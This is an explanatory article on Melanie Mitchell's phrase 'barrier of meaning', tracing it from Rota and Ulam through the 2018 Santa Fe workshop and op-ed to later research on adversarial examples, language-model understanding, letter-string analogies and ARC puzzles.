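# The "barrier of meaning": Melanie Mitchell's phrase for what AI lacks

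## Where does the phrase come from, and what does it mean?

The "barrier of meaning" is the supposed gap between processing inputs successfully and understanding the situations they describe, as humans do. The mathematician and philosopher Gian-Carlo Rota used the phrase in 1986, in an essay in memory of a friend. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell used it in 2018 as the title of a workshop in October and in a November op-ed for The New York Times, *Artificial Intelligence Hits the Barrier of Meaning* (2018). In the op-ed, she argued that artificial intelligence (AI) lacked humanlike understanding, the ability to grasp situations through common sense, abstraction and analogy.

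Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, studies how people and machines form abstract concepts and make analogies. According to Quanta Magazine's *The Computer Scientist Training AI to Think With Analogies*, she was teaching high school mathematics in New York when she read *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, tracked down its author, the AI researcher Douglas Hofstadter, and talked him into giving her an internship.

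In 2018, Mitchell was writing mostly about deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. A neural network is a long calculation containing adjustable numbers, called weights. To train one to label photographs, engineers feed in an image, compare the output with the label a person gave, and shift the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After millions of such rounds, the network can label photographs that were not in its training data, even though nobody has written a definition of, say, a cat. Large language models are trained the same way on text. The network predicts the next fragment of a passage, and the actual next fragment serves as the label. Developers often train the model further to follow instructions and to reason in steps. Large language models were at an early stage when the op-ed appeared.

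Researchers compare AI systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with known answers. A high score can mislead, because a system may have found a shortcut, a pattern in the data that yields right answers without the ability the test's makers wanted to measure. If every photograph of a cow in the set has grass in it, a network can score well by detecting grass, but it will then fail on a cow on a beach. Failure on inputs that differ from the training data in ways that would not trouble a person is called brittleness. Someone can exploit brittleness deliberately with an adversarial example, an input altered so that the system errs even though people find the change trivial or cannot see it.

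### Rota's essay on Ulam

The friend was Stanislaw Ulam, a mathematician at the Los Alamos laboratory, where Rota was a consultant. The essay first came out in the journal *Physica D*, and Rota reprinted it in a 1997 collection as *The barrier of meaning*. It begins as a memoir of Ulam, then turns to his views on logic. *Rota's variation on the eidetic identity* (Lobo, 2023) quotes the passage in which Ulam argues that formal logic captures very little of how people think. People see a piece of metal as a key, and the man in a car as a passenger. Logicians have exact rules for "and", "or", "implies" and "not". Ulam wanted mathematicians to write such rules for the word "as", and thought AI would not get far until they did.

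A machine can apply those rules without any idea of what the statements are about. "A and B", for example, is true exactly when A is true and B is true, whatever A and B mean. There is no comparable rule for deciding when a piece of metal is a key. Its shape and chemistry are not enough, because a thing is a key only where there are locks and people who want to get through doors. Similarly, the man in the car is a passenger there and a patient an hour later in a waiting room, though a camera would record no change in his body. So anyone who sees a key or a passenger has added something to the physical data, and what they add depends on context.

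Rota had discussed more everyday examples the year before. A child watching people come out of an airport gate can tell that they are arriving, but a robot that detects walking cannot, because arriving involves no extra leg movement. Distinguishing migrating birds from birds that are merely flying poses the same difficulty. Rota concluded that perception always involves purpose and anticipation, and that a machine able to see would need some of both. Nobody had built such a machine, but he added that building one might be less mysterious than it sounded.

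Rota and Ulam also found evidence against the logic of their day in ordinary words. In Los Alamos Science's *Conversations* (1987), Rota reports that logicians take "but" to mean the same as "and", and Ulam flatly denies that it does. "She trained for years but lost" is true in just the same cases as "She trained for years and lost", though it also conveys that the speaker expected something else.

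It is hard to say how much of this was Ulam's own. Lobo treats the position as common to Ulam, Rota and Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, the philosophical study of how things appear to consciousness. Rota taught Husserl's ideas at MIT for years. In his introduction to *Indiscrete Thoughts* (1997), Rota lists the essay among his critiques of reductionism, meaning claims such as that the workings of the mind reduce to the brain. In the book's foreword, the philosopher Robert Sokolowski explains the alternative with a game of chess. A checkmate depends on the movement of pieces made of wood or plastic, yet it is as real as the plastic. On this view, perception likewise depends on what strikes the eye and goes beyond it.

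None of this rules out a machine that perceives keys and passengers. If checkmate can be the same with wooden or plastic pieces, it is not obvious why meaning should require neurons. Rota's argument also has a narrower weakness. He claims both that seeing depends on context and that somebody must first describe this dependence mathematically. The second claim suited the AI of the 1980s, when programmers wrote rules by hand, but deep learning does not need such a description in the same way. Nobody formalised "cat" before networks learned to label cats, and Rota's argument leaves open whether a network can learn "as" from examples.

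### From a question to a belief

Rota wondered "whether or when artificial intelligence will ever crash the barrier of meaning", which leaves open both that AI never will and that it soon may. Mitchell quotes this sentence nearly every time she uses the phrase, then adds a definition that Rota's sentence does not contain. In the Santa Fe Institute's announcement of the 2018 workshop, the barrier is "a belief about humans versus machines", namely that humans "actually understand" the situations they meet and AI systems, "at least current ones", do not.

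Rota's doubt was about a future event, and it grew out of one problem, context in perception. Mitchell's version describes the present and covers understanding of every kind. It also makes a flattering claim about humans, which gets much less scrutiny than the claim about machines. The definition in Mitchell (2020), *On Crashing the Barrier of Meaning in AI*, her report on the workshop, says that today's systems do not "yet" have humanlike understanding, which leaves open whether machines could ever have it. She also says that the internal representations of AI systems fail to capture the rich meanings that people bring to perception, language and reasoning. This is awkward to test, because researchers mostly observe behaviour and have to infer from a system's errors what its representations leave out.

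### The workshop of October 2018

Mitchell organised the workshop with the computer scientists Barbara Grosz and Dawn Song. For three days thirty people met at the Santa Fe Institute, among them the roboticist Rodney Brooks, the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik, Irene Pepperberg, known for her work with parrots, and Fernando Pereira of Google. The organisers had sent out five questions beforehand:

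- By what mechanisms do humans and other natural systems extract meaning from experience, and could AI borrow them?
- How far do current AI systems need to understand a situation in order to perform reliably, above all outside their training?
- How far do they need to understand in order to explain their decisions?
- Does a lack of understanding leave them open to adversarial examples, and is there a defence that does without humanlike understanding?
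- How can anyone determine whether a system actually understands?

According to Mitchell, all the participants shared the intuition that AI lacked humanlike understanding and was limited as a result. They listed "correlates" of understanding, features that go along with it in humans and other living things, rather than trying to define the word. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, had called such terms "suitcase words" because people pack so many different meanings into them.

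The foundation was core knowledge, the basic concepts of objects, number, space and other minds that humans have from birth or acquire very early. Other animals have some of these concepts too. A baby soon has expectations about how things move and what other people are trying to do. Most AI systems start without any of this knowledge.

People build abstractions on this foundation. In standard machine learning, the test items resemble the training items, so a system can do well by interpolating between cases it was trained on. People and most animals go beyond such cases by forming an abstract idea from a few examples and applying it to a new situation by analogy. This is Mitchell's own field, and her use of the phrase here is closest to Rota's. The Center for Research on Concepts and Cognition, Hofstadter's research group, describes a scale of recognition that runs from a red apple on a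 table, through a mess on the back seat of a car, to a mess in a friend's romance. The group calls this kind of "seeing" the core of human thought. Recognising a romance as a mess means seeing one thing as another, which is what Ulam wanted to formalise.

One participant proposed testing abstraction with the word "jump". A machine that understands the word should be able to jump when told to, point out who or what is jumping in a scene, and show a jump with two fingers. It should also jump without hitting the ceiling, and jump gently when people are near. Engineers could meet the first two requirements with unconnected programs, one that turns the word into a motor command and another that labels videos. Showing a jump with two fingers is harder because fingers have no knees or feet, so the machine can reproduce only the pattern of a jump. Avoiding the ceiling takes some grasp of physics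 that isn't in the instruction, and jumping gently near people takes some idea of what frightens or hurts them. The test is strong because the machine has to use a single concept in all these situations, so a shortcut that works in one is of little use in the next. Its weakness is that it assumes the machine has a body. A language model can describe a two-finger jump and warn about the ceiling, but the test doesn't specify whether that counts.

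Several participants contrasted the passive training of neural networks with the way living things seek information. In one example, mothers talking to babies unknowingly favour sounds close to the boundary between phonemes, and the babies pay special attention to these edge cases and generalise from them readily. Much of machine learning theory, by contrast, assumes that examples come independently from one fixed distribution.

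A learner needs both a model of what causes what and metacognition, a model of its own thinking, to know what to look for. A doctor who orders one more test has noticed that she doesn't know enough yet, and knows where she is likely to find the missing information. The workshop counted causal models and metacognition as separate correlates, but metacognition makes active learning possible.

Embodiment divided opinion more. Its supporters hold that understanding comes from a brain and a body acting together in the world, so a program without a body cannot have it. They point to infants, who begin to understand other people's goals only once they can reach for objects themselves, and to the physical metaphors people use for abstract things, such as a "warm" greeting. Mitchell calls these ideas controversial. She also notes that having a body is clearly not enough, since robot vacuum cleaners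 have bodies and understand little.

A list like this is limited as a standard for machines because it records what accompanies understanding in animals, which may not be required for understanding itself. Aircraft, for example, fly without the feathers that birds have. The workshop had no agreed way to tell which correlates any system must have to understand and which ones animals just happened to evolve.

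### Benchmarks, and Minsky's objection

Participants were also unhappy with how their field measured progress. Journals and conferences rewarded a new best result on a famous benchmark, and original work without one was hard to publish. Systems had quickly passed human scores on SQuAD, a set of more than 100,000 questions about short texts, but Mitchell judged at the time that answering questions in general was still very hard for machines. The systems were using shortcuts, which one participant called "cheap tricks".

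The Winograd Schema Challenge showed how hard it is to keep shortcuts out of a test, even one designed specifically to resist them. Each item contains an ambiguous pronoun that readers resolve with common sense. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", for example, "it" is the trophy. Later researchers found subtle biases in the items that let statistical programs do well. In "The lions ate the zebras because they are predators", a program can resolve "they" using only the fact that "predators" appears more often near "lions" than near "zebras".

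Participants disagreed about the remedy. Some wanted many small, independent test sets, others wanted to retire each benchmark quickly, and a few wanted to give up benchmark competitions altogether. One remarked that "in any set challenge there are likely to be cheap tricks". That may well be true, but it gives believers in the barrier a ready excuse to discount any success. The charge is only a suspicion until somebody finds the trick, as happened with the Winograd items.

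Mitchell quotes a deeper objection to her own project from Minsky, who wrote in 1980 that words like "believe", "know" and "mean" serve well in daily life but are "technically too coarse to support powerful theories". He thought they were at best first steps towards better concepts. If he was right, whether a machine understands is several questions, which may have different answers. A workshop participant similarly demanded that those who think understanding is one unified process show it in the data on human minds and brains. Mitchell replies that sciences often have ill-defined concepts at their centre, such as "gene" and "force". That is partly fair, but physicists could measure forces long before they agreed on what a force was, whereas the workshop ended with no agreed measure of understanding.

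### The phrase after 2018

Mitchell used the phrase again in the title of a talk at MIT, *Artificial Intelligence and the "Barrier of Meaning"*, soon after her book *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* came out in 2019. By then she was asking the more practical questions of what AI systems need to understand to be reliable, and which domains require humanlike understanding at all (a machine that sorts parcels might need very little).

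Mitchell varies in how strongly she links AI's failures to a lack of understanding. The abstract of the talk says that a lack of true understanding can account for the limitations and vulnerabilities of AI. In the 2020 article, she writes only that the lack "may underlie" them, and adds that researchers still disagree on whether more data or more layers would be enough. The cautious version fits the evidence better because, although a system without understanding would be brittle, a system that had seen too few examples might be brittle too.

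## What did the 2018 op-ed argue, and does the argument work?

The journal *Information* reprinted The New York Times op-ed in February 2019 with twelve references, which make it possible to check Mitchell's examples against the studies she had in mind. Her argument runs as follows:

1. Deep learning systems fail where people do not, often after changes that people would barely notice.
2. People avoid these failures because they understand the situations they are in.
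3. So the systems lack humanlike understanding.
4. Bigger networks and more data are unlikely to supply it.
5. The field should therefore go back to its roots as an interdisciplinary science of intelligence.

Mitchell treats AI's lack of understanding partly as common knowledge. She writes that "anyone who works with AI systems knows" this, and that the systems' failures underscore it. Readers who doubt it have only the failures as evidence, so for them the argument depends on how well failures can show a lack of understanding.

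Her mildest examples are mistakes about words. Her phone transcribed "The bareheaded man needed a hat" as "The bear headed man needed a hat". Google Translate translated the "pen" in "I put the pig in the pen" as "stylo", the French word for a writing pen. Systems built on large language models now rarely make such mistakes, because they are much better at using the rest of a sentence to work out what a word means. The studies she cites describe failures that are harder to fix.

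### Distracting sentences

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added one sentence to the end of each text in SQuAD, the set of questions about short texts. To write the sentence, they replaced names, numbers or adjectives in the question with similar or opposite ones, made up an answer, and turned the result into a statement. Paid workers then corrected the grammar. One text mentioned that John Elway had played in Super Bowl XXXIII at the age of 38. In the added sentence, a quarterback called Jeff Dean had the jersey number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". Before the sentence was added, a program correctly answered "John Elway" when asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. Afterward, it answered "Jeff Dean".

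Across sixteen programs, the average F1 score, which measures how far the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one, fell from 75.4 to 36.4 out of 100. People's scores fell from 92.6 to 79.5, but this version of the test used up to five added sentences, one at a time, and counted only the worst answer, so ordinary slips also lowered the scores. With a single sentence picked at random, people's scores fell by only 3.4 points, while the programs' average still fell to about 47.

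Later programs had the same weakness. In *Power in Numbers*, Marcus (2024) repeated the attack on a newer model, ELECTRA-Small, whose score dropped from 83.9 to 29.2. Today's large language models do better, though how much better depends on the distraction. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added irrelevant material to eleven benchmarks. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025, averaged 77.8 without the added material, 70.8 when it was a random document, and 48.0 when it was text written to resemble the question. The look-alike text lowered the model's score by about four points on contest mathematics, but from 84 to 33 on questions that require facts from several documents.

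*The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) reports more favourable results from testing models with public weights on four-step deductions with irrelevant rules mixed in. Most stayed accurate with 32 irrelevant rules, and some made no errors even with 128, although one dropped to 65% accuracy with 64. So the failure persists in 2026, mainly where the irrelevant material looks like an answer.

### Elephants, paddles and stop signs

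The op-ed's best-known example comes from *The Elephant in the Room*, by Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018). They cut an elephant out of one photograph, pasted it into a picture of a living room, and moved it around. An object detector, a program that draws a labelled box around each thing it finds, often missed the elephant and once labelled it a chair. It also stopped detecting a cup and a book elsewhere in the room, and changed a chair's label to "couch".

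This happened less often than the op-ed suggests. In a count over 29 photographs, a pasted object changed the detection of other things at 20.6% of the positions tried. When the researchers counted only positions where it covered none of those things, the share was 4.5%. (Both figures depend on how large a shift in a box counts as a change, and under the strictest criterion they are several times higher.)

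Object detectors still had blind spots of this sort in 2025. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) describes tests of Grounding DINO, which looks for whatever object the user names. When researchers used an image generator to add a robot at random places on a road, the detector consistently missed it in certain regions of the picture. An object's location affected detection more than the kind of object it was.

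Models that answer questions about pictures can also be distracted. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?*, added true but irrelevant details to 506 images. The score of OpenAI's GPT-5 fell slightly, from 81.6% to 78.1%. Surprisingly, models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning lost more than the models they were built from. One base model lost 6.3 points, while its five reasoning versions lost between 8.1 and 12.8. In many of the wrong answers, the reasoning included the irrelevant detail as evidence.

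Mitchell also wrote that programs with "superhuman" skill at a game are lost when someone changes it slightly, for instance by moving the paddle. One of her sources is *Schema Networks* (Kansky, Silver and colleagues, 2017), which used Breakout, a video game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. The researchers trained a network on the standard game with A3C, a common method of learning by trial and error, and then raised the paddle by a few pixels. The network averaged 0.6 points per game, or 11.1 if it also received information about the objects on the screen. The researchers' own program, which learns rules of cause and effect between objects, averaged 41.4.

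This is weaker evidence than it looks. Kansky and colleagues worked for a company, Vicarious, and were promoting a rival to the method that failed. They also give no score for A3C on the standard game, so readers can't tell from their figures how far its performance fell or whether it was superhuman to begin with. It is less clear than in the other cases whether the failure persists. The failure probably does persist in networks trained on only one layout, because they still have no chance to learn about others.

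The stop sign is an adversarial example. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues stuck black and white strips on a real stop sign. They had computed the pattern from the weights of the network they wanted to fool and made sure it worked from many distances and angles. The network labelled the sign "Speed Limit 45" in every laboratory photograph and in 84.8% of the video frames filmed from a moving car.

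Mitchell describes this as making a self-driving car's vision system mistake the sign for a yield sign, but the intended label was a speed limit. The researchers had also built the network themselves, and it was 91% accurate on ordinary signs. They cropped each picture to the sign by hand, which a car would have to do on its own. With looser, partly random cropping, the intended error occurred about 70% of the time. The threat remains, though. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) presents stickers meant to work on any street sign, so that an attacker would not need a separate pattern for each.

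### Does failure show a lack of understanding?

These results are real, and most of the failures still occur in some form. The claim that they show a lack of understanding is harder to defend, because there are other explanations for the failures.

The simplest explanation is a mismatch between the training data and the test. A cut-out elephant has unnaturally sharp edges, and few of the training photographs show elephants in living rooms. Rosenfeld and colleagues raise this possibility, but they got similar errors by copying an object within a single photograph, so strange combinations cannot explain all the errors. They also point to the detector's design. It works on rectangles, so it mixes features of the background with those of the object. In one picture the program labelled a half-hidden cat a zebra, and when the researchers blanked out everything except the cat, the label changed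 to "cat". An error like that is very weak evidence about whether the program has a concept of cats.

If mismatched data is to blame, the right data should fix the failure. Jia and Liang tested this by retraining one program on texts with added sentences. Its score on such texts rose from 34.8 to 70.4, but fell back to 39.2 when they moved the added sentence to the beginning and used different fake answers. The program had apparently learned to ignore last sentences and a few familiar fake answers. Marcus had more success by adding four or five such sentences to each training text, after which the model scored over 70 on most versions of the test. Both sides can cite these results, since more varied data largely fixed the failure, but a person who understands the text needs no such practice.

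A more surprising explanation applies to adversarial examples. Most researchers had regarded them as glitches. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that they exploit patterns which really do predict the right label, but which people cannot see. Suppose a network has to tell cats (label y = +1) from dogs (y = −1). A feature is any function f that turns an image x into a number, such as a measure of how furry the animal looks, scaled so that its average is zero. The feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

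E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0.

It is robustly useful if this remains true when an attacker makes the worst small change δ that the rules allow:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

A feature that meets the first condition but not the second is useful but non-robust. Ordinary training reinforces a network's use of any feature that predicts the label, whether or not the feature is robust.

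To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues made invisible changes to each training image until a standard network mislabelled it, then gave the image that wrong label. A picture of a dog, for example, might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these images, which all look mislabelled to a person, and tested it on normal images with correct labels. In the hardest version, every image of one class received the same wrong label, so anything a person could see in the pictures would teach the network the wrong answer. The new network was still right 43.7% of the time on a set with ten classes, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% after normal training. It can only have learned this from the invisible changes, so they must carry real information about cats and dogs.

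Ilyas and colleagues grant that adversarial examples can have other causes. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls them "adversarial bugs" when they do not directly use such features and look like blind spots in one particular set of weights. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) presents many of the invisible patterns as entangled with features that people do recognise, which would make the networks less alien than they seem. The philosopher Cameron Buckner points out in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) that a pattern can help prediction and still be an artifact, like a lens flare in a photograph.

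This finding supports Mitchell's claim that the networks do not see as people do. She had complained that they rely on "shallow features", and a pattern that an invisible change can reverse seems a fair example of one. But the finding also rules out the idea that the networks were responding to mere noise, which makes it harder to say that they grasp nothing real.

People make perceptual errors too. Buckner describes an experiment in which researchers altered a picture of a cat so that people who saw it only briefly often took it for a dog. In another, people looked at nonsense images that networks had confidently labelled, and for most of the images they guessed the network's label at rates well above chance. The experimenters suggested that the networks capture what things look like but cannot distinguish this from what things are. People who understand cats can still mistake one for a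 dog, so a single perceptual error does not prove a lack of understanding.

Mitchell's best reply is that the kind of error matters more than the rate. She called the systems unreliable in "unhuman-like ways", and Jia and Liang's figures support this. When the added sentence made a program answer wrongly, the program took its answer from that sentence 96.6% of the time. People did so 27.3% of the time, and many of their other errors were ordinary slips. The programs also did better when the question repeated a phrase from the text word for word, which suggests that they were matching words. This is much stronger evidence than a low score because it also indicates how the programs got their right answers.

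The reply is limited because an unhumanlike error is a sign of an unhumanlike process, not necessarily of a lack of understanding. Mitchell mostly keeps to the safer claim that the programs do not understand "in any humanlike way".

### Three claims in one

The op-ed makes three claims without distinguishing them, though each needs different evidence. One is that the systems of 2018 lacked humanlike understanding. The case for this is good for the reading programs but weaker for the object detectors, since engineering explains some of their errors. The evidence is also about particular programs, so it does not apply to later ones that work differently.

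The op-ed also argues that reliability requires understanding. Ilyas and colleagues supply a partial counterexample. They made a second training set with most of the non-robust features removed, and a network trained on it in the ordinary way was much harder to fool, though it would be odd to say that the network now understood cats. But this kind of reliability covers only small changes of a type specified in advance. The op-ed is more persuasive about open-ended settings such as driving. A self-driving car might fail to notice a pedestrian in unusual light, and nobody can list every such situation beforehand. It is a plausible guess that common sense is the only practical protection in such settings, but the workshop had still treated this as an open question a month before the op-ed.

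The claim that scale will not supply understanding has the least support. Testing it would require enlarging the networks or the training data and seeing whether the failures shrink, which none of the four studies did systematically. Rosenfeld and colleagues found that the strongest detector they tried failed along with the weaker ones, but they compared only a few designs from a single year. Mitchell relies instead on the field's history, in which decades of work on common sense had brought little progress and earlier forecasts of human-level AI had failed.

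Some readers who discussed the op-ed on the technology site Slashdot noticed the gap at once. One argued that fixing the pig in the "stylo" required only better pattern recognition, since people also work out the meaning of "pen" from the animals in the sentence. Another objected that Mitchell never explained why the field should change course when it could refine its existing methods. A third replied that nobody really had a different approach or knew how to improve the current one.

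## Have later AI systems crossed the barrier?

After 2018, developers kept the same approach but trained far larger networks on far more text. The results gave evidence about the effect of scale that the op-ed did not have. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion weights. Models of this kind soon wrote fluent prose and answered questions on almost any subject, and researchers began to argue about whether the models understood any of it.

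### The dispute over language models

The linguist Emily Bender denies that later systems have crossed the barrier. In 2020 she and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text learns the form of language, roughly which words go with which, but not what the words are about. In their thought experiment, an octopus taps the cable between two people stranded on separate islands, learns the patterns in their messages and starts answering in place of one of them. It can manage small talk, but when the other person reports an angry bear and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, it can't help, because it has never connected "bear" or "stick" with anything.

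Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies much of deep learning, thinks the models do understand. His main argument is that a network cannot predict the next word very well without understanding the words before it.

Both arguments have gaps. Bender's covers only systems trained on text alone, whereas today's leading models also learn from images and by trial and error. Hinton's assumes that predicting well requires understanding, but a system can sometimes predict well without it. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) describes how BERT, a language model from Google, came close to human scores on a test of matching statements to arguments. Other researchers then noticed that words such as "not" helped predict the right choice. When they rewrote the items so that these words no longer helped, BERT did about as well as random guessing.

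Mitchell and her colleague David Krakauer also cite a 2022 survey of 480 language researchers. In it, 51% agreed that a model trained only on text, given enough data and computing power, could understand language "in some non-trivial sense", and 49% disagreed. The question was about what is possible in principle, so some who agreed may still have thought that the models of 2022 understood nothing.

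Mitchell and Krakauer suggest there may be more than one kind of understanding. People compress their experience into concepts, mental models of what causes what, which they can build from little data. Language models instead store an enormous number of correlations. Each approach may suit different problems, and AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, already makes predictions that no person could. Mitchell and Krakauer also ask whether it would still make sense to call correlations "shortcuts" if they did everything that understanding does.

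This position is more generous than the op-ed's, but it makes the barrier harder to test. The two also suggest that any test may contain correlations that allow near-perfect scores without humanlike understanding. If so, no score could settle whether a system has that understanding, and researchers would have to find out how it reaches its answers.

### Letter strings in a rearranged alphabet

Hofstadter devised letter puzzles for studying analogy, and Mitchell worked with him on programs that solve them. For example, if abc changes to abd, what does rst change to? Most people say rsu, because the last letter changes to the next one in the alphabet.

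If b and u trade places, the alphabet begins a, u, c, d and later runs r, s, t, b, v. The puzzle is then what rst changes to if auc changes to aud. The answer is rsb, since b now follows t. A solver who understands the idea of a next letter should do about as well as before, while one who relies on familiar sequences will tend to say rsu.

*Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2022) reported that GPT-3 beat university students on most types of letter puzzle in the ordinary alphabet. *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024) added rearranged alphabets and alphabets made of symbols. On the simplest puzzles, averaged over all the alphabets, people got 75% right, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. People did about equally well with every alphabet, but the models did worse with the altered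 ones, especially those made of symbols. The gap was smaller on harder puzzles because people did badly too. On puzzles with three complications at once, such as doubled letters, reversed order and irrelevant letters in between, people got 26% right and GPT-4 about 20%.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu had already answered an earlier version of this work in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024). They attributed the failures to counting, arguing that a solver has to convert letters into positions in the strange alphabet and that language models were known to count badly. When they let GPT-4 write and run code, it looked up the positions and did about as well as people on 120 puzzles. Its mistakes were also similar, since 46% followed a valid but less abstract rule, compared with 39% of people's mistakes.

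Lewis and Mitchell reply that nobody needs to know that b is the 21st letter of a rearranged alphabet to see that it comes after t. In their control test, GPT-4 was right every time when asked which letter came next in such an alphabet, so an inability to find the next letter can't explain why it failed the puzzles. They also found a similar drop in puzzles made of rows of digits, which involve no alphabet. When they moved the blank from its usual place in the bottom right corner, GPT-4's score fell from 81% to 48%, while people's went from 72% to 77%.

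Still, GPT-4 must often have found the abstract rule in the experiment with code, because looking up positions only helps a solver that has worked out what to do with them. It lacked a reliable way to apply the rule to unfamiliar material.

Lewis and Mitchell did not test models trained specifically to reason in steps. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) reports that two small models with public weights largely solved abc-to-abd puzzles in the ordinary alphabet after seeing two examples. The mirror-image rule, which replaces the first letter with the one before it, was harder. One model got the changed letter right only 23.6% of the time, although it always copied the last letter correctly.

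### Right answers and wrong rules

Researchers have put more effort into the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet built the puzzles on core knowledge to make comparisons with people fair. An early version of OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason in steps, scored 88% on a set of these puzzles soon after the 2024 contest. People had averaged 64% on a somewhat easier set.

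In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), including Mitchell, investigated how o3 and similar models got their answers. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler puzzles, each based on one concept, such as "inside and outside". They asked each model for the rule as well as the finished grid, then judged whether the rule was the one the puzzle's makers intended.

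In one puzzle, the rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. A human participant and Claude Sonnet 4 both stated exactly that rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by colour number, and deleting the first two. Developers usually give models the grids as arrays of numbers, in which blue is 1 and red is 2, and Gemini treated these arbitrary codes as quantities. Its rule fitted all the examples but gave the wrong answer on the new grid. In another puzzle, a similarly odd rule from Claude gave the right answer.

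The table shows results for models that could also run Python code. The last column covers right answers to puzzles that were presented as numbers, except for people, who saw only images.

| | Right answers, numbers | Right answers, images | Intended rule, images | Right answers with an unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 29.2% | 40.0% | about 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 5.8% | 23.5% | about 27% |
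| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 6.9% | 14.4% | about 19% |
| People | not tested | 73% | not collected in full | about 7% |

Psychologists separate performance, what someone does on a test, from competence, the ability the test is supposed to measure. When the puzzles are given as numbers, accuracy overstates the models' competence. o3 gets slightly more right answers than people do, but for more than a quarter of them it gave a rule that missed the point of the puzzle and might fail on the next grid. When the puzzles are given as images, accuracy understates the models' competence. All three models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid, partly because they misjudged the grid's size.

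In Mitchell's summary, models gave the intended rule for about 70% of their right answers and people for about 90%. The human figure is less certain because it seems to leave out the roughly 19% of people's right answers for which the rule was missing or too unclear to classify. If all of those rules had been unintended, people's share of unintended rules would be about 26%, close to o3's. That is unlikely, but the true gap could well be smaller than 20 points. Beger and colleagues also concede that nobody has tested whether people would use the same shortcuts if they saw numbers instead of colours.

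Newer models are similarly uneven. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles, each with ten test grids instead of three. The best model tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right, but got all ten right on only 23% of the puzzles. If its successes had been spread randomly across the grids, it would have got all ten on about 1% of the puzzles (0.63 to the power of ten), so it probably did have the rule for a fair number of them. It did best on puzzles about the centre of a grid and worst on counting and on "same or different". The team tested only models with public weights. The paper gives no human scores on the new puzzles, so it is unclear how often people would get all ten.

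Mondorf and colleagues also compared the patterns of activity that different puzzles produced inside the models. Puzzles with the same operation, such as recolouring or moving objects, tended to produce similar patterns even when the grids looked different. That suggests real abstraction, though of operations more than of concepts like "inside". The researchers have not shown that the models use these patterns to find their answers.

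### Mitchell's "alien intelligences"

Mitchell's keynote at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, centred on experiments like these. She wrote it up as *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. She proposes studying AI the way psychologists study babies and animals, whose minds also work differently from those of adults and whose abilities also can't be judged by asking them. She asks researchers to follow six principles: beware of seeing human qualities in machines; test rival explanations with control experiments; vary the test items; look for mechanisms; separate performance from competence; and analyse errors and publish negative results.

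Her example of a control experiment is Clever Hans, a German horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oscar Pfungst showed that Hans failed if he could not see the questioner's face, or if the questioner did not know the answer. The horse was using tiny changes in people's expressions to tell when to stop tapping.

In another example, a 2007 experiment seemed to show that babies prefer puppets that help others. Critics pointed out in 2012 that the helped puppet bounced at the top of its hill, and babies may just like bouncing. In 2024, a repeat across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. Claims about what humans understand from infancy can therefore fail in the same way as claims about machines. This matters because the idea of a barrier of meaning is partly a belief about humans.

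By 2026 Mitchell had softened her tone, but her position had not changed much. In March she told the writer Benjamin Riley that dealing with novelty takes analogy and "world models", internal models of how things work. "I don't think large language models yet have that kind of capacity," she said in Riley's *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human* (2026). She was agnostic about whether intelligence needs a body, and thought people owe much of their generality to living among other people. In August she argued in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) that AI works through non-human mechanisms and that science lacks adequate methods for measuring them.

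### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a newer version of ARC released in March 2026, directly tests the capacity that Mitchell found missing. It consists of small games with no instructions, so the player has to find out by experiment what each action does and what counts as winning. The score depends on how few actions the player needs compared with people new to the game, and 100% means matching or beating the human baseline on every level.

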